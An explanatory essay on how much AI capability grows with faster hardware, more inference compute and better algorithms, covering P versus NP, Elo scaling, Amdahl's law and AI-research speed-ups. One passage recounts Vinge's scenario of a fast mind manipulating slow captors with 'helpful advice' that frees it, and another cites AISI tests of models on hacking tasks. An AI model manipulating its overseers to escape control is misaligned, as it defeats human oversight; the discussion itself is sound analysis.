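# How much an AI gains from faster hardware and from algorithmic breakthroughs, and whether computational complexity limits the gain

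## What do "faster" and "a better algorithm" mean, and what are P and NP?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a computation needs, and how quickly that need grows as problems get larger. Its best-known open question is whether P equals NP, which means, roughly, whether a computer can quickly find the answer to any problem whose answers it can quickly check. People have used the theory on both sides of the debate about how capable an artificial reasoner could become.

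Some people expect speed alone to make a reasoner far more capable, since one that ran 1,000 times faster than a person would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. Others expect more from the discovery of an algorithm that would let whoever had it do things nobody can do now. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, and the comments under it discuss both ideas. The essay argues that each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount of capability, so a 1,000-fold speed-up, which is about ten doublings, adds about ten equal steps. One commenter objected that better algorithms often help much more than better hardware. Another, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, thought that a person with a fast algorithm for a logic problem called SAT could probably gain a dominant influence over human society, starting within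 weeks. He also thought it extremely unlikely that such an algorithm exists.

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt both hopes. The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length to rebut him, holds that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, so each further increase in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last. Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* goes further, arguing that hard problems limit what any intelligence can do, however clever it is. These claims depend on a few technical terms.

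### Speed and growth

Raw speed is the number of computing steps done per second. A faster chip increases it without changing the algorithm. A constant-factor improvement makes a computation faster by the same factor at every problem size. Programmers get such improvements by cutting wasted steps or by arranging data so that the processor waits less for memory. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, careful code and specialised hardware together can make a program several orders of magnitude faster.

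An asymptotic improvement makes running time grow more slowly with problem size, so the gain increases as problems get larger. For example, sorting a list of n items by comparing every item with every other takes about n²/2 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them, takes about n log₂ n. For 1,000 items, merge sort needs about 10,000 comparisons instead of 500,000, a 50-fold gain. For a million items, it needs about 20 million instead of 500 billion, a 25,000-fold gain.

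Computer scientists write growth rates in big-O notation. Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017) defines a running time f(n) as O(g(n)) if there are constants A and B such that f(n) ≤ A·g(n) + B for every n. A program that takes 5n² + 100 steps is therefore O(n²), with A = 5 and B = 100. The notation leaves out the constants by design, so a program has the same big-O growth rate on a slow machine as on a fast one.

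Suppose several programs can each just finish an input of size n = 50 in an hour. A machine 1,000 times faster can run 1,000 times as many steps in that hour. If the number of steps grows as n², the input can be about 32 times larger, because 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. If it grows as n³, the input can be 10 times larger, because 10 is the cube root. If it grows as 2ⁿ, each extra unit of size doubles the work, and 1,000 is about ten doublings, so the size can rise only from 50 to about 60.

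| Cost grows as | Largest input in an hour | The same hour, 1,000 times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50,000 | 1,000 times larger |
| n² | 50 | about 1,580 | about 32 times larger |
| n³ | 50 | 500 | 10 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | about 60 | about 10 units larger |

The increase in the last row is the same for any starting size. According to OpenDSA's *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures*, a program whose running time grows as 2ⁿ and that solves a problem of size 1,000 in an hour would reach only about 1,003 in the same time on a machine ten times faster.

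A constant-factor improvement of 1,000 would produce the same table. Only an asymptotic improvement moves a problem from one row to another, and that can help more than any plausible increase in machine speed. University of British Columbia's *Computer Science CS211* reproduces running times from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson, which assume a million steps per second. An input of size 60 takes 0.216 seconds if the algorithm needs n³ steps and 366 centuries if it needs 2ⁿ. A machine 1,000 times faster would cut the 366 centuries to about 37 years.

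### P, NP and one small formula

Theorists' main distinction is between polynomial growth (n, n², n³ and so on) and exponential growth. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps no larger than a polynomial in the input's length. The length is the number of symbols needed to write the input, so a 300-digit number has length 300, even though counting up to it would take roughly 10³⁰⁰ steps.

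The line between polynomial and exponential time doesn't always separate fast algorithms from slow ones. For any input of realistic size, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps beats a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson grants this but answers that such algorithms are rare. Most of the problems in P that people care about need linear, quadratic or cubic time, and most of those apparently outside it need time that grows explosively. Polynomials are also technically convenient, because a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program is still polynomial, and P is the same class on any ordinary computer.

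NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time when given a proof. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", though people often assume they stand for "not polynomial". One example is whether a round trip through 200 given cities can be shorter than 10,000 kilometres. The proof is a route, and the computer checks it by adding up the distances. Another example is whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a million symbols, in which case the computer checks the formal proof itself. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the computer can ignore the supplied proof and solve the problem itself.

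SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Aaronson gives a small example with three variables:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (y or not z) and (not y or z)

Each bracket is a clause, and all six must be true at once. The third clause fails only if y is true and x is false, and the fourth only if x is true and y is false, so together they force x and y to be equal. The last two clauses force y and z to be equal in the same way, so all three variables must have the same value. But the first clause fails if they are all false, and the second fails if they are all true, so no assignment satisfies the formula and the answer is "no". Without the second clause, the answer would be "yes", because setting all three variables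 to true satisfies the other five clauses, which anyone can easily check.

Trying every assignment of three variables means checking 2³ = 8 possibilities. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential growth on every formula. An algorithm that only answers "yes" or "no" to whether a formula is satisfiable can also be used to find a satisfying assignment. If the answer for the whole formula is "yes", we set the first variable to true and check whether the rest is still satisfiable. If it isn't, the variable must be false. We then do the same for each remaining variable, so n variables take n further questions.

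SAT matters beyond logic because a computer can rewrite every other problem in NP as a SAT problem. This rewriting is called a reduction, which is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, one problem in NP is to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The reduction gives each region three variables, one for each colour. It adds one clause per region that requires at least one colour, and three clauses per border that stop the two regions from sharing red, green or blue. A map with 50 regions and 120 borders becomes a formula with 150 variables and 410 clauses, and any assignment that satisfies it gives a valid colouring. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that every problem in NP can be reduced to SAT. The general reduction lays out the program that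 checks proofs as a circuit of logic gates, then translates each gate into a few clauses. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when some proof would pass the check.

A problem in NP to which all the others reduce in this way is NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp added the travelling-salesman problem (the round trip above), graph colouring and others to the list, and theorists have since added thousands more. Any two of these problems reduce to each other, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give one for everything in NP, so P would equal NP. That algorithm could still be useless if it took n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. When people talk of a dramatic breakthrough, they mean a practical SAT algorithm, one that solves every SAT instance in polynomial time with a small exponent and modest constants.

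Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. One reason is that nobody has found such an algorithm in half a century of work on these problems. AI companies announced proofs on closely related problems in late 2026, but RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*, a Polish news report on those results, still treats P versus NP as open.

### Problems beyond NP

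Some questions that sound like search problems do not obviously fit into NP. One example is whether a formula has a shorter equivalent, which means that *there is* a shorter formula that agrees with it *for all* assignments. Even if someone supplies the shorter formula, checking that the two agree may take exponentially many trials. The polynomial hierarchy is the family of problems that one can state with a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for all" clauses like these. NP is the level with a single "there is". If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses into P, because an algorithm that eliminates one of these clauses in polynomial time can go on to eliminate the next.

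In board games the number of alternations is no longer fixed, because a larger board allows longer games. White has a winning position if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move such that, for every reply, and so on until White wins. Deciding who wins at chess or Go on an n × n board, with a polynomial limit on the number of moves, is typically among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Aaronson notes that chess might therefore stay hard even if P = NP.

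Without the limit on moves, n × n chess moves up to EXP, the class of problems solvable in a number of steps that is exponential in some polynomial of the input's length. Theorists have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that perfect play in this version takes exponential time. The classes nest: P lies inside NP, NP inside the polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXP. P and EXP provably differ, so at least one class in this chain must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved this for any particular class. These results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board, so they imply nothing about how well a program can play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which is a single finite case.

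Uncomputable problems lie outside all these classes, because no algorithm can solve them in any amount of time. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would settle whether any mathematical statement is true or false. The work of Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running, is also uncomputable. A practical SAT algorithm could search for proofs up to a chosen length, but it still could not settle every mathematical statement.

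### Worst cases, typical cases and approximate answers

P and NP classify problems by worst-case difficulty, so an algorithm counts as polynomial only if it stays within its polynomial bound on the hardest inputs of every size. Average-case difficulty, which is measured over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, can be very different. Quicksort takes on the order of n² steps to sort its worst inputs, while merge sort needs only n log n, yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that Quicksort is usually faster. The same essay reports exact solutions to travelling-salesman instances of up to 85,900 cities, far too many for brute force. Neither fact conflicts with P ≠ NP, which requires only that every fast algorithm fail on some inputs. Cryptography needs more than P ≠ NP. It depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on randomly chosen inputs, and worst-case hardness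 alone would not guarantee that they exist.

Accepting an approximate answer can help as much. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. How much approximation helps depends on the problem, though. In one version of SAT, every clause contains exactly three different variables, and the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight ways to set three variables makes a clause fail. A slightly more careful method guarantees that fraction in polynomial time. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee any fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even if only for formulas that can be satisfied completely, then P would equal NP.

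## How much does more computing power add to performance?

The 2010 LessWrong essay on doublings argues that each doubling of a resource brings an equal gain in capability, a rule it calls the curve of capability. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to another about twenty years later. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times larger, but the two felt much the same, which the author attributes to each having doubled the machine's memory. The main example is chess, where each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points. Looser examples include the size of animal brains, the energy of rockets and the time a programmer spends on a program, where a second year makes a real difference but one extra day after the first year makes none.

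Go programs also gain a roughly constant amount from each doubling of computing power, but only since they adopted Monte Carlo tree search. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some of them could not make use of a faster processor. Monte Carlo tree search judges a move by playing out many random games that begin with it, so more computing power allows more games and a better estimate. The gain therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the problem, and can be zero with the wrong algorithm.

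The author admits one exception, human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over five or six million years. That is only about 1.6 doublings, but it took them from a small niche to mastery of the planet. The author argues that a chimpanzee is already a highly developed system that lacks one ability, symbolic thought, so adding it made everything else far more useful. The author didn't expect AI to repeat the jump, since researchers haven't neglected any promising area for long. This explanation preserves the rule, but it also implies that a small addition can cause a huge jump when a system lacks one part, and nobody has a list of the parts that AI systems lack.

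The author also chose the examples, so they can't show how general the rule is. Measurements are a better test, and the best ones come from games.

### Chess, Go and Hex

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If one player is rated Δ points above the other, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

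When IBM's team was planning Deep Blue, the chess computer that later beat world champion Garry Kasparov, they estimated that every tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points, or about 60 per doubling. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared this estimate with the record of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points, or about 73 per doubling.

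The two figures are close, but they measure different things. Deep Blue's team estimated the value of speed alone. The historical trend covers programs that different people wrote in different decades, and the later ones had better algorithms as well as faster machines. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, though they acknowledge that this figure includes the effect of algorithmic changes that programmers needed in order to use the faster machines.

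The way chess programs work gives a reason to expect their ratings to rise by a constant amount with each doubling of speed. A program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead would mean evaluating a million. Each tenfold increase in speed therefore adds one move of depth, and each doubling adds about 0.3 of a move. The expectation of a constant gain assumes that every extra move of depth makes the program stronger by about the same amount.

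In Go, Thompson and colleagues found almost the same slope, 246 points for each tenfold increase, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, partway through the period they studied, probably accounts for some of the rest.

A cleaner experiment, described in Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), kept the algorithm fixed. Jones used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method by which a network learns a game by playing against itself. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised the best achievable rating by about 500 points, or about 150 points per doubling, twice the chess figure. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024)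 describes similar straight-line trends for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

Performance follows an S-shaped curve, with a constant gain per doubling of computing power only in the middle, and the length of that middle section depends on the game. The LessWrong essay predicts that the chess curve will eventually flatten, because a finite (though enormous) computation would solve the game. Small Hex boards already show this flattening. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and Jones's networks improved until they matched it, after which extra computing power could not improve them further. The curve is also flat at the low end, because a network needs a minimum amount of training before it beats random play. That minimum grew about fourfold each time the board got one size larger, and the amount needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold.

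Those figures are for training. Jones tested the effect of thinking time by taking trained networks and changing only how many positions they searched before each move, from 1 to 512. Their ratings again followed an S-curve. Training and thinking time could also replace each other. With ten times as much training, a network needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same rating.

### Weather, proteins and oil

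Games have exact rules and feedback that is easy to get, so the pattern may fit them better than it fits practical problems. Thompson and colleagues also looked at three practical fields, and in each one a tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly fixed improvement.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 points | 88% |
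| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 points | 49% |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | error falls by 0.33 °F | 0.1 °F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2 points | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploratory wells | success rate rises by 43 points | 13 points | 85% |

The weather record is the strongest of the three. The US weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Computing power grew by about 48% a year, or tenfold roughly every six years. The forecasts' progress looked steady from decade to decade only because computing power was growing exponentially.

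Forecasting models divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the blocks affect one another. Halving the length of a block in each dimension takes about eight times as much computation. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, since small initial errors can grow into large ones. This can multiply the work by another 50 to 100. One common goal is a model with blocks 1 km wide and more detailed physics, which would need about 2,000 times as much computing power. If the historical trend continued, an increase of that size would reduce forecast error by about 1.1 °F.

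The protein result is based on five systems, including DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from a series of prediction contests and could extract computing figures for only these five. They had to estimate the figure for AlphaFold 1 from a different program. The systems also used different methods, so five data points are too few to separate the effect of computing power from that of better design.

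The oil result is weaker still. It covers only BP, because the researchers dropped the other three companies they had meant to study, two for lack of data and one because its numbers looked implausible. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that alone would add 228 points to a success rate that can't go above 100%. The analysis offsets this gain by assuming that the success rate would otherwise have fallen by 14 points a year as companies used up the easier sites. A different assumption about that decline would change the 43-point estimate a lot.

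All of these are correlations over time, but Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power is the cause, because engineers in these fields test it directly. Before asking for money for a faster machine, for instance, NOAA can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. That's a good argument that more computing power helps, but it doesn't show that the size of the historical trend is right.

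### Language models that work for longer

Language models allow a newer and more direct test, because a developer can give a trained model more inference compute for each task without changing the model. Researchers usually measure this compute in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

OpenAI drew attention to this kind of scaling when it introduced its o1 model in 2024, with a chart that showed accuracy in a mathematics competition rising in a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that the chart's horizontal axis was logarithmic. Each equal step to the right multiplied the amount of computing, so steady gains in accuracy required exponential growth in computing. Ord found the same pattern in data for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on hard problems from the mathematics benchmark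 MATH.

A straight line on such a chart doesn't show that a model is reasoning well. The Forethought essay compares o1 with a brute-force experiment in which researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Accuracy in that experiment also followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but thought the published chart gave little evidence either way.

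In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published more detailed measurements. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which models could spend up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking problem. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets, and many got stuck early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. A full 50-million-token run cost around $10 on average.

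McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the test to other subjects by running six models on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model could summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and could submit multiple answers. In half of the runs, it was also told whether each submission was correct. The table gives the average gain from the largest budget that evaluators typically use to the largest that the researchers allowed. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget over that range.

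| Benchmark | Token budgets compared | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
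| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | less than 0.1 points |

The small total for TerminalBench is misleading, because the comparison covers less than half a doubling of the budget, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, the budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

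The averages also hide large differences between models. In a test on only twelve FrontierMath problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a longer simulated attack with 32 steps, two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability. The other, the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

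AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. A model can run a program or try out an attack, see what went wrong and change its approach. In a medical conversation it can't test its answer this way, and thinking for longer may only lead it back to the same one. This fits the benchmarks above fairly well, though models can also run code in SWE-Bench Pro and still gained little at the top of its range.

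The scoring makes the gains look larger than those an ordinary user would see. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

The gain also depends on whether the extra computing goes into one long attempt or many short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting one long attempt into ten short ones with the same total budget raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where longer attempts had barely helped, the share rose from 50% to 78% under a pass-or-fail version of its scoring. Someone would still have to pick out the good answer from the ten. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with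 one long one.

### What a constant gain per doubling is worth

A constant gain per doubling sounds like a case of diminishing returns, since each step costs twice as much as the one before. Whether it really is one depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose two identical chess programs play a match, and one of them gets a machine about 1,000 times faster. At an assumed 60 points per doubling, ten doublings add 600 points, and the formula gives

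1 / (1 + 10^(−600/400)) ≈ 0.97

The faster program would be expected to score about 97 points out of 100 against an opponent it had previously matched. With only one doubling, it would be expected to score 59.

This is because Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, as some commenters under the LessWrong essay objected. Ignoring draws, every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. At 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, the odds grow as the square root of the speed, so a 1,000-fold speed-up turns even odds into about 32 to 1. The same chess results thus show logarithmic returns in rating points but a power law in odds. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* makes the same conversion for AlphaZero's ratings.

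In a toy model by Jones, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computing power as its opponent draws two-thirds of the numbers, so it wins two-thirds of the time, which is close to what Jones found in Hex. Extra computing power never stops helping in this game, because a player's chance of winning always equals its share of the total. But the advantage comes entirely from having more than the opponent, so if both players get machines 1,000 times faster, their chances of winning stay the same.

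Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the chess ratings themselves and got an exponent of 0.05. This makes the returns look tiny, but the exponent means very little because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change it without changing the predicted result of any game.

Unlike chess, weather forecasting has no opponent. If the trend held, a 1,000-fold increase in computing power would cut NOAA's three-day forecast error by about 1 °F, or about a third of the 2017 error. That would help farmers and power companies, but it wouldn't give NOAA anything like the advantage that the faster chess program has over the slower one.

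The choice of scale matters just as much for language models. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to its study of hacking tasks, measures each model by its 80% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A 20-fold increase in computing made the horizon about 7 times longer, or a little over 1.5 times longer per doubling. Each doubling therefore adds more hours than the last, although it raises the success rate in similar tasks by only a constant number of percentage points. The estimate comes from narrow hacking problems, and the relation between tokens and human time could be different for other tasks.

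Some goals also require a minimum amount of computing power. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none of the models it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Someone who needed the whole attack to succeed would have gained nothing from doubling the budget until a doubling took it past that point. Similarly, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that logarithmic returns may rule out expensive queries for everyday use, but that a single $100,000 research query could still be worthwhile if it solved an open problem that a $100 query couldn't.

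Without such a threshold, cost can determine whether more computing power is worth using. The Forethought essay gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles in its most expensive setting. At the time, each puzzle cost the model about $3,000 to solve, while an untrained person would have solved it for about $3.

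## What holds back a reasoner that only thinks faster?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's estimates of what such an emulation could do. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

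Transistors are probably fast enough for an AI to think much faster than a person. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that a digital brain could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if imitating one firing of a neuron took 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. This argument is about hardware and doesn't explain how to build such a brain.

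To a mind this fast, the rest of the world would seem almost frozen. At 10,000 times human speed, a teacup would take more than an hour of the mind's own time to fall one metre. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers a million-fold speedup, at which the mind lives through a year every thirty seconds and light travels only 300 metres per subjective second. A message from London to New York would take about five subjective hours, so a mind with parts in both cities would spend much of its time waiting for messages between them.

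### Fast thinking and better thinking

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed was the most important kind of superiority. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called fast human-level thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

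Vinge still took weak superhumanity seriously. He imagined you locked in your house, able to talk only to captors who thought a million times more slowly than you. He had little doubt that, after some years of your own time, you could give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Speed is a large advantage in any contest where both sides depend mainly on thinking.

The dog example shows that extra time helps only with problems that a mind could solve eventually. Even on those problems, a mind whose only method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n would gain little, since a million-fold speed-up raises the n it can handle by only about 20.

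But people, unlike dogs, can improve their methods by writing things down, inventing notation and building tools. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists two other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but can all do the same things indirectly, because each could eventually create the others. If he is right, a fast human-level mind could use its extra time to design a better mind. How soon it succeeded would depend on how much of that work was thinking.

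### Amdahl's law

The standard way to calculate how much a slow part limits the whole comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl (1967) of IBM argued against the idea that connecting many processors would make computers much faster. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even if all the other work took no time, the computation could then run only five to seven times faster.

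Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name is easy to derive. Suppose a project takes time T, and a share p of that time goes on work that can be made s times faster. The rest still takes (1 − p)T, and the faster work now takes pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − p). In an example from a Saylor Academy course text, 95% of a program's work can be sped up, so the program can never run more than 20 times faster. The table applies the formula to a project in which only the thinking gets faster.

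| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |

Some parts of scientific research stay slow however fast the researcher thinks, such as experiments, data collection and waiting for other people. A medical trial that follows patients for five years, for example, would take just as long. AI research also has to wait for training runs. A week-long run would still take a week, which would be about 190 years of subjective time for a researcher who thought 10,000 times faster than a person.

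Sandberg (2018) points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. A faster mind gains only because it can think more between outside events.

The value of p depends on the project. Proving a theorem is nearly all thinking, while testing a new drug mostly isn't, so the same reasoner could be 20 times faster at one job and 5% faster at another. The value also depends on where the project begins and ends. A chemist who finds a promising molecule in a minute has finished that task, but perhaps only a small part of the work of producing a medicine.

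### Doing the work differently

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same when part of it gets faster. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely keep the work the same when they get a new machine. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the original work was serial, so Amdahl's formula implies a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times. They reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

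They did this by giving the larger machine larger problems. A finer simulation adds a lot of parallel work, but loading the program and reading the data take about as long as before, so the serial share shrinks as the problem grows. But Gustafson's figures measure the extra work done in the same time. Someone who only wanted the original small problem solved would still face Amdahl's limit.

A fast thinker could do something similar by choosing questions that need a lot of thought for each experiment. It could also run fewer experiments. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 50 days of thinking and ten five-day experiments, run one after another. Instant thinking alone cuts the project to 50 days, a twofold speed-up, which is the most the fixed formula allows. If the thinker also works out that two of the experiments would settle the question, the project takes ten days, a tenfold speed-up.

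Vinge thought humans could solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, because people can imagine what would happen and discard most bad ideas, while natural selection has to test each change on real animals. But imagination works only as well as the knowledge behind it. If two theories of a disease both fit all the existing data, thinking alone can't show which one is right, and someone has to collect new data that could distinguish them.

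In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much an AI company would lose if its researchers had much less time. They argue that a company whose researchers had much more time should gain by a similar factor. The table gives their main figures. An H100 is an Nvidia chip used for AI.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
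| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | the median at a leading AI company | a typical mix for a company that has grown fast | all equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Companies with more working time have fewer chips, so all three companies have the same total amount of computing.

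Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. By symmetry, they think AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times faster. They argue that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped, but that AutomatedCorp wouldn't be much faster, needs a reason for the difference.

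Their guess already allows for a large bottleneck, since 50 times the speed, 50 times the staff and better researchers together give only a 20-fold gain. Still, under Amdahl's law, a 20-fold gain requires at least 95% of the work to get faster, unless the researchers find ways to need less of the other work.

The symmetry could fail if a week is too short for people to get started, which would make SlowCorp unusually bad, or if companies already have roughly the right balance between researchers and computing. Greenblatt and Lifland compare the second possibility to growing wheat, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop but one with 100 times more gains little. They doubt that the comparison holds for AI, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and researchers have kept finding good uses for it.

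A commenter replied that the scarce resource is the number of experiments on models close to the largest size, which hasn't grown in the same way. AutomatedCorp has no more computing power than NormalCorp, so it couldn't run more of these experiments. Tests on very small models might not help, since a model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, may be unable to learn the skills that a new training method is meant to teach. Another comment suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a final model trained with about 1,000 times less computing power, which would let it run many experiments near that size but give up the equivalent of about four years of algorithmic progress.

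I think this objection is stronger than the wheat comparison because it identifies a specific input that fast researchers would lack. But the thought experiment can't show how well small experiments predict large ones, which is an empirical question.

### One fast mind or many slow ones

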